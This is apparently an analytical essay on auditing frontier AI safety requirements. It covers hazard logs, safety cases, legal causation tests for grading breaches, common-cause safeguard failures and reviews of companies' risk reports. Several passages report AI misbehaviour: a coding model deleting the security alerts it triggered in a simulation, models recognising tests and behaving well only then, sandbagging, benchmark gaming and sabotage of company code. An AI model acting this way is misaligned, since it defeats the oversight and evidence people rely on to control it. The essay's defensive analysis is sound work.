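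| Hazard | A novice gets substantial help from the model towards a biological weapon. |
| Who is protected | Anyone the weapon could reach, whether or not they use the product. Interests: life and health. |
| How the duty reduces the hazard | A novice has to get round the classifiers, which takes 500 hours. The model's help would save only 300. |
| Assumptions | The test requests resemble real ones. The testers are at least as skilled as novices. Nobody has a stolen copy of the model. |
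| Evidence | Results from testers paid to get round the classifiers. A daily count of exchanges, compared with the number the classifiers checked. |
| Sign of a broken link | The two counts differ, or a tester gets round the classifiers in under 300 hours. |
| Owner | Head of safeguards, who must repair the link or restrict access within a month |
| Other purposes served | Secondary purpose: finding users who repeatedly seek such help. Side effect: fewer chemical weapons requests get through. |

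Clymer and colleagues set the time limit at one month, as a placeholder for however long a company needs to notice and correct a problem. Their imaginary company therefore has to estimate the risk a month ahead and act before the estimate passes the risk limit.

There is some reason to think a requirement can stay linked to the harm it is meant to prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that classifiers can withstand general-purpose jailbreaks at a cost low enough for everyday use. They judge each response in the context of its conversation, which makes dangerous requests harder to disguise. The expensive check runs only on exchanges that a cheaper one has flagged, which saves money.

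The requirement includes a daily count because of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. In May 2025 the company published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, which argued that its safeguards met its own standard. That same month, a gap began in its classifiers' coverage of contractors. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access through the affected platforms. Someone who checked only the classifiers' logs would have seen nothing wrong, because the unchecked exchanges were missing from them. Comparing those logs with a separate count of all exchanges should have revealed the gap on the first day.

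Anthropic later had another model search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also acknowledged that its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company had relied on an unchecked assumption about where its classifiers ran.

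The record covers only novices. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so the company would need a separate record for experts, with different tests. Classifiers can also block legitimate scientists. The safeguard itself creates this hazard, which belongs in the log just as drivers steering around a closed barrier do.

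### The classifiers in a GSN argument

The record supplies most of a short GSN argument.

| Element | Text | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The model gives novices no net help towards a biological weapon. | Top claim |
| Context C1 | "Net help" means that the model saves a novice more time than it takes to get past the safeguards. | Defines a term in G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over each route to the model | Supports G1 |
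| Assumption A1 | A novice can reach the model only through the company's systems or a stolen copy. | Applies to S1 |
| Goal G2 | The classifiers check every exchange on the company's systems. | Supports G1 through S1 |
| Goal G3 | Getting round the classifiers takes a novice longer than the model's help would save. | Supports G1 through S1 |
| Goal G4 | No novice obtains a usable stolen copy. | Supports G1 through S1, not yet developed |
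| Assumption A2 | The test requests resemble real ones. | Applies to G3 |
| Solution Sn1 | Daily comparison of the two counts | Supports G2 |
| Solution Sn2 | Testers' results | Supports G3 |

Clymer and colleagues include a claim much like G2, that the safeguards will remain in place and effective as long as the model is in use. Anthropic's trouble with contractors was a failure of G2, which is easy to treat as a formality while concentrating on G3, the harder research problem.

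G4 shows why the company cannot judge the classifiers in isolation. However good they are, they have no effect on a thief who runs the model on other computers.

### Encryption of stored weights

In Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, deployment measures address particular kinds of misuse, while security controls aim to prevent the theft of model weights. The second record is for one of these security controls.

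| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | The company encrypts every stored copy of the model's weights and keeps the keys elsewhere. |
| Hazard | A thief copies the stored weights and runs the model without safeguards. |
| Who is protected | Anyone whom misuse of the stolen model could harm. Interests: life, health and property. |
| How the duty reduces the hazard | A thief who has only the encrypted files cannot run the model. |
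| Assumptions | The thief does not also get a key. The company knows where every copy is. Other safeguards protect the weights while the model is running. |
| Evidence | Searches of storage systems for unencrypted copies, records of who used each key, and an outside test of both |
| Sign of a broken link | Someone finds an unencrypted copy, or a key in the same place as the files, or a use of a key that nobody can explain. |
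| Owner | Head of security, who must also tell the head of safeguards |
| Other purposes served | Secondary purpose: protecting the company's investment from competitors |

The assumptions matter more here than the encryption method. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypted storage does little against an employee who can copy them from a running machine. If the company recorded the hazard only as "theft of the weights", a reader could easily think this requirement covered every kind of theft.

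The entry on who is protected also affects later decisions. Suppose the model is three years old and the company no longer sells it. If the record listed only the commercial purpose, a manager could reasonably stop paying to encrypt the old copies. But the model could still help someone build a weapon, so the main reason for the duty remains.

The head of security has to tell the head of safeguards about a broken link because the classifier record relies on the assumption that nobody has a stolen copy. If someone does have one, G4 in the argument fails, even though the classifiers haven't changed.

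### The York proposal

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York proposed a GSN argument whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its setting. They then divide the argument by hazard. Their two examples are dangerous output about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

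For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons branch, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model not to reproduce any that it still learns. They also verify users' identities and monitor outputs. This follows the usual order in safety engineering, which is to eliminate a hazard if possible, then reduce it, and then have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

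By that standard, the classifier argument above starts too late, because it begins with a dangerous model and leaves out whether the company could have trained a less dangerous one. The record would be better with another line for the alternatives the company considered earlier and its reasons for rejecting them.

The York researchers have three main complaints about existing safety cases for frontier AI, besides the narrow focus on release.

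- Some borrow the reputation of safety cases without the methods. Advocates point out that other dangerous industries use them, but that is a reason for confidence only if the AI versions work in a similar way.
- Some attach evidence directly to a claim with no argument in between. One published template did this for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.
- They define hazards inconsistently. Giving a model the wrong goal is a known hazard, but some definitions count only harms that cost billions of dollars or thousands of lives. It is unclear whether a wrong goal becomes a hazard only at that scale, and who decides.

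Feakins and colleagues use "X%" as a placeholder for the results in their case study, such as the claim that filtering the training data reduced harmful outputs by X%. They also don't say what value of X would be enough. Their diagram shows how to organise an argument, but not that anyone could complete one for a real model.

### How others have answered, or could

The York researchers' complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on release is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who had already described a safety case as a living document in 2024. They advised developers to sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and update it after release when, for instance, someone finds a new jailbreak. The York researchers acknowledge that this paper discusses, though only briefly, the whole life of a system. Their complaint applies better to worked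 examples like that of Clymer and colleagues, which covers the period after release in detail but contains little about training.

A defender of the narrower examples could reply that a company can usefully start with a sound argument about one safeguard and connect it to others later. The York researchers worry that separate arguments miss how stages of development affect each other. The two records above have the same weakness, although their cross-reference deals with one such connection.

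Defenders could also argue that engineers' methods depend on knowing what a system is for. Nobody designs a frontier model to help with weapons, and developers often discover what it can do only by testing it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for such a system. Even the best way to word the top claim is an open question. But this uncertainty makes a record of assumptions more useful, because more of the argument depends on them.

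The York side's best evidence is the review of Google DeepMind's case, because the reviewers examined a real document. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. In the published case, Google DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm but did not define the term, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also had no access to any hazard analysis or to safety requirements derived from one.

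Google DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight would catch anything cruder. Barrett and colleagues point to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The update caused this damage without any concealment, because the normal checks failed and it reached many machines at once. A hazard log that included "an accepted change causes widespread damage" would have given Google DeepMind a reason to question its assumption.

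This is one case, and the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on it when releasing the model or published it only as research. They praised the company for publishing it and found its argument unusually explicit.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that companies should concentrate on safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt argues that people who have to explain why a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. The problem would be worse at an AI company, which would probably go ahead even if it could not make a good case. A risk report would instead collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, without having to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

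Greenblatt also gives the best counterargument, which is about the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Readers of a public safety case would therefore probably conclude that the company cannot show its model is safe, which would seem like a reason to stop. If the company published a collection of evidence instead, they might conclude that nobody has found compelling signs of danger and that it can continue.

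Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to produce bad safety cases and doubts that pointing this out would make anyone act. The suggested compromise is to put a safety case inside the risk report, where others can criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to bad ones. That is true but not very reassuring, since experienced engineers wrote the Nimrod's bad safety case. A company can reduce the problem by including unfavourable results in its evidence field and assigning someone outside the team to look for signs of a broken link. Neither step helps if the company would release the model regardless of the findings.

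### Does naming one harm disclaim the others?

The main objection to the record is that it could help a developer escape responsibility. If the classifier record names novices and biological weapons, and an expert then uses the model for an attack, the company can argue that the classifiers were never meant to prevent that kind of attack. The German investor in the patent fund lost to a similar argument about the broker's licence. A developer has more temptation to limit its responsibility this way because it writes the purpose itself. As in Porat's railings example, a company that expects to pay for fewer harms may also take fewer precautions.

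Even an honest list of harms can miss those that involve more than one entry. Barrett and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework assesses misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, but not combinations such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

The objection is weaker where the duty comes from a statute, because a court would ask what the lawmakers meant, and a company cannot narrow a statute by writing a narrow purpose in its own files. The objection is stronger under a law like California's SB 53, which penalises companies for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. Leaving the purpose out would not necessarily help victims. The owners of the dredging vessels lost their claims over the sunken barge because the court found nothing to show that the inspection rules were meant to protect them.

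One remedy is to state that the listed purposes are not exclusive. This takes little effort and fits the Austrian rule that a claimant can rely on a secondary purpose. However, if the company replaces its list with "all harms from AI", an auditor has nothing specific to test. It is better to keep the hazard narrow and add a separate sentence: "This record explains why the duty exists and does not limit responsibility for other harms." That sentence prevents the record from being used as a disclaimer, but it creates no responsibility beyond what the law already imposes.

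A general duty of care covers more harms, because it applies whether or not anyone listed the harm, as in the Georgia wheelchair-ramp case. But it normally helps only after someone has suffered a loss, and the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done, with little settled practice to compare against. The duty may not cover purely financial losses, and the German motorcyclist's case shows that even broad protection of health and property has limits.

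Courts and regulators can also read each duty in light of its broader aim, as the EU's code of practice requires. This is useful against a company that follows a duty's wording but defeats its purpose, for example by running its classifiers without letting them block anything. It is a less dependable answer to disclaimers, because a purpose can narrow a rule as well as widen it. In Jutta Leth's case, the EU's Court of Justice used the directive's aims to narrow the words "material assets".

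The general duty is therefore the most important of these remedies, and the non-exclusive wording is worth including because it is so easy to add. A purposive reading works best when a developer tries to evade a duty that already exists. Lawmakers could strengthen the general duty by giving injured people access to the developer's records, including the evidence against each link. The document the developer might have used as a disclaimer could then help show what it knew.

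## Judging a violation by the harm the rule targets

Once a company has recorded which hazard each requirement addresses, an auditor can judge how serious a violation is. The auditor usually has to make this judgment when no harm has occurred, and it may determine whether the company corrects some paperwork or stops a release.

### Six steps

The procedure below combines the courts' questions with the engineers'.

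1. Establish what the rule required and what the company did.
2. Name the hazard that the requirement addresses.
3. Ask whether a breach of this kind makes that hazard more likely or more severe.
4. Ask whether compliance would have made a difference on this occasion.
5. Check what else relied on the requirement, such as other safeguards or test results.
6. Grade the breach, and record it whatever the grade.

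Naming the hazard early makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient purpose for the rule afterwards. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes a rule at the AI company xAI against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. That argument has some merit if the hazard is a chatbot misleading people in conversation. Gallagher takes the hazard to be loss of control, which is arguably a greater risk when a model acts on its own.

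The third step concerns breaches of that kind in general. At the imaginary level crossing, testing the barrier sensors every 2,100 hours instead of every 2,000 would raise the barriers' contribution to the hazard from 30 to 31.5 occurrences per billion hours. That increase hardly matters, but testing them yearly, as the operator first planned, would have exceeded the limit for the whole crossing.

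The fourth step is about a single occasion, and its answer can differ from the third step's. In a Bavarian case, a driver sped through a village, passed the sign that ended the speed limit, and then hit a cyclist while driving at a lawful 83 km/h. If the driver had kept to the limit in the village, the cyclist would have crossed before the car arrived. But the driver would also have missed the cyclist by setting off a few minutes later or by speeding even more. Obeying the limit in a village doesn't generally make accidents further along the road less frequent, so the breach did not raise the risk of such an accident.

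The grades could be as simple as these:

| Grade | When it applies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The breach did not noticeably raise any hazard | Record it and watch for repeats |
| Moderate | The breach raised a hazard, but compliance would have made no difference this time | Correct it by a set date and recheck whatever relied on the requirement |
| Serious | Compliance would have prevented harm or changed a decision, or another safeguard no longer works without the requirement | Correct it before releasing the model or using it further |

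If the evidence leaves a question open, the auditor should use the higher grade until the developer supplies better evidence.

### The lorry and the cyclist

The best-known German case on the fourth step is *BGHSt 11, 1*, which the Bundesgerichtshof decided in 1957. A lorry with a trailer overtook a cyclist on a straight road at about 27 km/h. The trailer passed 75 centimetres from the cyclist's elbow, although the driver should have left between 1 and 1.5 metres. The cyclist fell under the trailer's rear wheels and died. A sample of the cyclist's blood showed an alcohol level of 1.96 per mille, or almost 0.2 per cent.

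The driver had broken the rule, and passing so close makes accidents more likely. But a cyclist that drunk would very probably have panicked and swerved into the trailer even if the driver had left enough room. The court held that the driver was guilty of negligently causing the death only if proper driving would have prevented it, and that any real doubt counted in the driver's favour.

Other lawyers use different tests. In *13 Os 85/75* (1975), the Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) ruled that a harm counts against the offender if the breach raised the risk compared with lawful conduct. The lorry driver might well be guilty on that test, since an extra half-metre gives even a drunk cyclist a better chance. *Rechtmäßiges Alternativverhalten* (2025), a worksheet for law students at Tübingen, describes a stricter view, under which an offender is guilty even if lawful conduct would have led to the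 same harm. The worksheet criticises this view because it would punish people whose breach did not raise the risk and may have lowered it.

An auditor can learn from the German court's question without adopting its rule about doubt. That rule protects an accused person from wrongful conviction. A company under audit risks at most a delay and some extra work, so doubt should count against the company.

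### Puppe's criticism

The fourth step requires imagining what would have happened if the person had complied. The German legal scholar Puppe, in *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law*, argues that courts have too much freedom in choosing what to imagine. Suppose a driver sets off with a broken indicator, stops at a junction and is hit from behind by an inattentive driver. The first driver could have obeyed the law by repairing the indicator, which would not have prevented the crash, or by taking the tram, which would have.

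Puppe's main example is a drunk driver who hit and killed a motorcyclist while driving at exactly the 100 km/h limit. The driver argued that a sober person could not have avoided the crash either. The Bundesgerichtshof convicted anyway, reasoning that someone so drunk should have driven more slowly and could then have stopped. But no speed is lawful for a drunk driver. Puppe thinks the court should have compared the driver with a sober one, since the law required sobriety.

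A second problem arises when two people break rules at once. A driver passed a stopped bus without leaving the required two metres, and killed a child who ran out from behind it. The court acquitted the driver because the child might have run out so suddenly that two metres would not have helped. But if the child had survived, they could have argued that looking first would not have helped either, because the car was too close and too fast. If the court accepted both arguments, neither person's mistake would count as a cause of the accident. Puppe instead asks whether the accident would have happened if both had behaved properly. If not, and if each mistake is enough to explain the accident, both people are responsible.

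Puppe would avoid imagining different conduct where possible. The method is to write a true and complete explanation of the accident, delete the breach from it, and check whether it still explains the accident. The crash at the junction can be explained without mentioning the broken indicator, so the indicator did not cause it. This works well after an accident, but most violations an auditor finds have led to no accident that could be explained. The auditor then has to imagine compliance, but can at least choose the comparison before seeing what it implies. For a late test, the right comparison is the same test done on time, not a world in which the company never trained the model.

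The problem of two wrongdoers can easily arise at an AI company. Suppose a classifier is switched off for a group of users, and the staff who should review those users' conversations don't. If someone in the group gets help with a weapon, the classifier team can say that a skilled user would have got past the classifier anyway and that reviewers should have caught the conversation. The reviewers can say they would have been too late. The auditor should ask what would have happened if both teams had done their jobs.

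### Recording breaches that made no difference

Passing a cyclist at 75 centimetres is still unsafe, despite the ruling on the lorry driver. The next cyclist might be sober, and a wider gap could then save their life. A breach that generally increases a hazard is worth recording even if luck or someone else's mistake made it irrelevant this time.

The record also lets other people check the excuse. The company that broke the rule usually claims that following it would have made no difference, which is a claim about something that never happened. If the auditor writes down the evidence for this claim, a later reviewer can recheck it when the model or its users have changed.

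Repeated violations can also reveal a problem that no single violation does. Five late tests, each with a good excuse, suggest that the team has too few people. If a company keeps breaking a requirement and the hazard never increases, the requirement may do nothing to prevent the harm it targets. The company will miss this if it records only serious violations.

### Anthropic's four shortfalls

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways it had not fully met the requirements. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. All four requirements addressed roughly the same hazard, that a model could become dangerous without anyone noticing in time to add safeguards. The grades below follow the table above and are not Anthropic's.

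| Shortfall | Did it raise the hazard? | Would compliance have made a difference? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished three days after the three-month deadline | Barely | Probably not, and staff used the time to improve the tests | Minor |
| A different test of autonomy from the one in the policy | Not if the new test was at least as demanding | Probably not | Minor, once someone has compared the two tests |
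| Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities | Yes, because the results could be too low | Unknown without repeating the tests | Moderate, if repeating them gives similar results |
| Tests in one domain not designed to establish a sixfold buffer | Yes, because nobody had measured the distance to danger | Unknown | Serious, unless other evidence shows that the model was far from the threshold |

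Anthropic's judgement is convincing for the delay and plausible for the changed test, which the company considered a better measure of whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The policy was ambiguous about whether changing the test also required changing the policy. But if a company can switch tests without telling anyone, it can also switch to an easier one. Running both tests on the same model would show whether the new test was easier.

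The missing techniques, which can make a large difference, included letting a model try a task several times and keeping the best answer, and prompting it to reason step by step. If a model succeeds on 10 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A test with one attempt would therefore understate the chance of success for a patient attacker who can recognise a good answer. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and disclosed the limitations in an internal report. Its public account did not include results that would let an outsider check that judgement.

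The buffer was a required distance between the model under test and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic measured it in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The buffer may matter more than the delay. Suppose, hypothetically, that effective compute grows fourfold in the 91 days between tests. A model that starts a factor of six below the dangerous level will still be below it at the next test. If that test is three days late, effective compute will have grown about 4.2-fold, which is still well within the sixfold buffer.

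Now suppose the real distance is only a factor of three, and nobody knows because no test measured it. The model becomes dangerous after about 72 days, 19 days before the next test is due. Finishing the test three days late extends the period of undetected danger from 19 days to 22. The missing buffer causes the problem, and the delay makes it slightly worse. The fifth step should reveal this, because the testing deadline is safe only if the model starts far enough from danger.

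In Anthropic's defence, it may have been unable to comply, because it had no technique that could establish the buffer with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, arguing that these were enough while abilities improved smoothly as models grew, and acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions in the future. This was a reasonable case for the models of 2024, and Anthropic did not announce that it was activating its stronger safeguards until May 2025, though its own tests also informed that decision. An auditor would want to know which domain lacked the buffer and whether the same domain also lacked the techniques, because a test that underestimates a model makes it look further from being dangerous than it is.

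### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In the Anthropic case, the company reported the breaches itself. In February 2026, however, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, began a dispute over whether OpenAI had committed a breach at all. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as OpenAI's first model with High cybersecurity ability because the company could not rule out that it had reached that level. Days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level.

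Few dispute that OpenAI spent five months monitoring the Codex models its staff used, or that it reviewed the models' actions only afterwards. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal use would require. So if the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI had not met the requirement.

The framework lists capability thresholds, their risks and the required safeguards in separate columns. The Midas Project relies on the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, where OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no condition about autonomy. The risk column describes a model that could get past sandboxes or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control over all other risks. OpenAI writes there that this could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long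 series of actions without human direction. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical post written before the dispute, also says that High cybersecurity ability "probably" triggers the safeguards. Another table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that table. OpenAI could reply that the row would still add a standard, since the other table lists a report only as a potential response.

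OpenAI's reading is an argument from protective purpose: the safeguards exist for a danger that requires two abilities, and this model had only one. Such an argument can help interpret an unclear rule, but, as in the German compensation cases, breaking a rule is still a breach even when the breach falls outside the rule's purpose. OpenAI could have recorded that it departed from the wording and explained why it thought the departure was harmless.

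The explanation would also have needed better evidence. OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. In its system card, it reported that the model solved 80 per cent of simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53 per cent for the previous Codex model, and said this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered, and finished the task. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it but rarely acted deceptively.

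OpenAI used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because OpenAI had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading of the rule.

On the Midas Project's reading, this was a violation, and a serious one by the grades above. Nobody needed to show that the model had hurt anyone, because the hazard was a loss of control over every other risk, and many other safeguards depend on that control. On OpenAI's reading, there was no violation, but the lack of a good test for autonomy still left the hazard unaddressed. An auditor could record that without settling the argument about wording.

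Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the argument before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating under SB 53, and the caption of its November lawsuit against OpenAI did not cite that law.

The attack on Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's defence for its later models. In a follow-up article in July, Nolan (2026) reported that the models involved had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could still say that a test is not a large-scale internal deployment, but that would be another argument about wording. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which in February could not trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. It says the monitors for its Astra model can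 do this, and that they cover training and evaluation as well as other uses.

### What a procedural review can find

Anthropic's yearly outside review covers procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes, so it mostly helps answer the first of the six questions. Under Anthropic's current policy, a reviewer could use dates and signatures to check whether a Risk Report came out on time and whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it. Other records would show whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version and whether the board got its quarterly update on suspected breaches.

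A reviewer of this kind in 2024 would have found the three-day delay immediately, and probably the missing buffer too. But they would have had no basis for treating the buffer as more important, because its importance depends on how close the models were to being dangerous. A reader might reasonably have assumed the two findings mattered equally.

Some of Anthropic's duties also begin only when the company reaches a conclusion. For example, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The reviewer can count the days from that determination, but whether Anthropic should have made it a month earlier is a substantive question.

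A company can have strong reasons to reach such a conclusion late. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. If a company gave in to that pressure but completed its paperwork, a procedural review would find nothing wrong.

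A reviewer would also struggle to find breaches that Anthropic had not noticed. The reviewer can ask Anthropic which departures from its safeguards it has tracked, but those could not have included the gap in the classifiers for contractors' chats until someone discovered it. To find the gap earlier, the reviewer would have had to test whether the classifiers were running.

The grade given to a breach also affects who finds out about it. If Anthropic confirms a staff report of a breach and decides that it involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and may tell the public. Otherwise the board hears of it in the quarterly update. The yearly reviewer is not there to judge whether the risk is material, but could check that staff had written down the hazard, the comparison they used and the reasons for the grade. An outside expert who reviews the company's risk analysis could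 then judge whether those reasons were sound.

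## Finding gaps, including those opened by revision

An audit that starts from violations can't find a hazard that no requirement covers. The auditor has to compare the hazards with the requirements to find one.

### A coverage check

Suppose a company has listed four hazards and written six requirements. In the table below, "Yes" means that the company has recorded a link.

| Requirement | Novice gets help with a biological weapon | Thief copies the weights | Model sabotages the company's code | Model helps someone break into networks |
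|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. A classifier checks every request | Yes | | | |
| R2. A classifier checks every answer | Yes | | | |
| R3. Staff encrypt all stored weights | | Yes | | |
| R4. Two employees must approve any use of the keys | | Yes | | |
| R5. An engineer reviews the model's code before the company uses it | | | Yes | |
| R6. The model stops work on any task after eight hours | | | | |

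The column for network attacks is empty. The company should first test whether the model can help with such attacks. If it can't, the company can record the result and decide when to test again. If it can, the company needs a new requirement, or a named person who accepts the risk and explains why. The company would need test results before writing "Yes" beside R1 in this column. That classifier already reads every request, but it was trained to recognise biology and may let through a question about firewalls.

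R6 isn't linked to any hazard. The company should find out why the rule exists before deleting it, much as aircraft engineers have to explain a derived requirement. Old emails might show that somebody wanted to save computing costs. The rule would still limit how long the model can work unobserved, so the company could record a small effect on sabotage as a side benefit. If nobody can find a reason or a useful effect, the company can drop the rule and record the decision.

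Preventing sabotage depends almost entirely on R5. The FAA would not accept an aircraft in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. An engineer can easily miss a harmful line, especially if the model writes code faster than people can read it, and R6 is little help because a harmful line takes seconds to write. The company needs a second safeguard that would fail for different reasons, such as denying the model any access to the code that monitors it. In the meantime, the company could plant errors in the code to measure how many the engineers catch.

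### Why counting safeguards misleads

Two classifiers seem to cover biological weapons well. If each misses one dangerous exchange in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss one dangerous exchange in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each classifier's failures have a cause that also defeats the other. For instance, the company may have trained both on the same examples, none of which were in a particular code. Out of a million dangerous exchanges:

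- R1 misses 10,000.
- A tenth of these, 1,000, have the shared cause, so R2 misses them too.
- The other 9,000 get past R1 for reasons that don't affect R2. R2 has separate failures of its own in 0.9 per cent of exchanges, so it misses about 81 of them.

About 1,081 exchanges in a million therefore get past both classifiers, almost 11 times as many as if their failures were independent. In general, if each safeguard fails with probability *p* and a fraction *β* of its failures are shared, both fail with a probability of about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². Here that is 0.001 + 0.000081.

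Nearly all of the 1,081 misses come from the shared cause. A third classifier with the same weakness would add another "Yes" to the table but reduce the misses only to about 1,001. Halving the shared fraction would reduce them to about 590 without a new classifier.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because they are calculated as if the outcome of each exchange were random, but a person who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time.

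Shared causes of failure also occur in practice. At Anthropic, one setting switched off both blocking and logging for contractors' chats. An auditor can look for such causes by checking what each pair of safeguards has in common, such as training data, a setting or an administrator. For example, R3 and R4 would both fail if one administrator could copy the keys without asking anyone.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

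A coverage table shows whether the company has claimed a link. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports that link. METR's staff did this for part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July.

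Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities at the time, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

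A reader who saw only the rating would have missed how fragile it was. No requirement keeps the models' abilities limited, and Anthropic is working to improve them. Unless its safeguards improve too, the main reason for the low rating will disappear, and the company may not notice. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had a similar concern.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

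METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, which would mean the company had missed its own warning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says the models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks. This is a likely difficulty, because such tests can't show how much further the models have improved.

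Both reviews depended heavily on expert judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

### When a model suspects a test

A test of a model's behaviour is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If it can recognise a test, it might behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

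Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden tendency, and a test exposes 80 of them. The 900 safe models all pass. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so passing reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Suppose that dangerous models recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do. Only ten of the 100 fail to recognise it, and the test exposes eight of those. The other 92 dangerous models pass along with the 900 safe ones, so a model that passes still has about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. The company sees the same passing result but learns almost nothing from it.

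A model isn't necessarily dangerous just because it suspects it is being tested, since a safe model can recognise a test too. Cotra describes a related problem: models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the benchmarks.

Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also gives four reasons to think severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely, including its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. If both of these rely partly on tests that models can recognise, they share a cause of failure, as the two classifiers do, and the four reasons together may be little stronger as evidence than one alone.

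Other evidence depends less on whether the model recognises a test. A search for unencrypted weights has the same result whatever the model suspects, and when people try to get round a classifier, the result depends mostly on the classifier. Tests of a model's abilities are vulnerable if the model might underperform on purpose. An auditor can mark every link whose evidence assumes that the model didn't recognise the test, then ask for other support, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

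### Hazards nobody has listed

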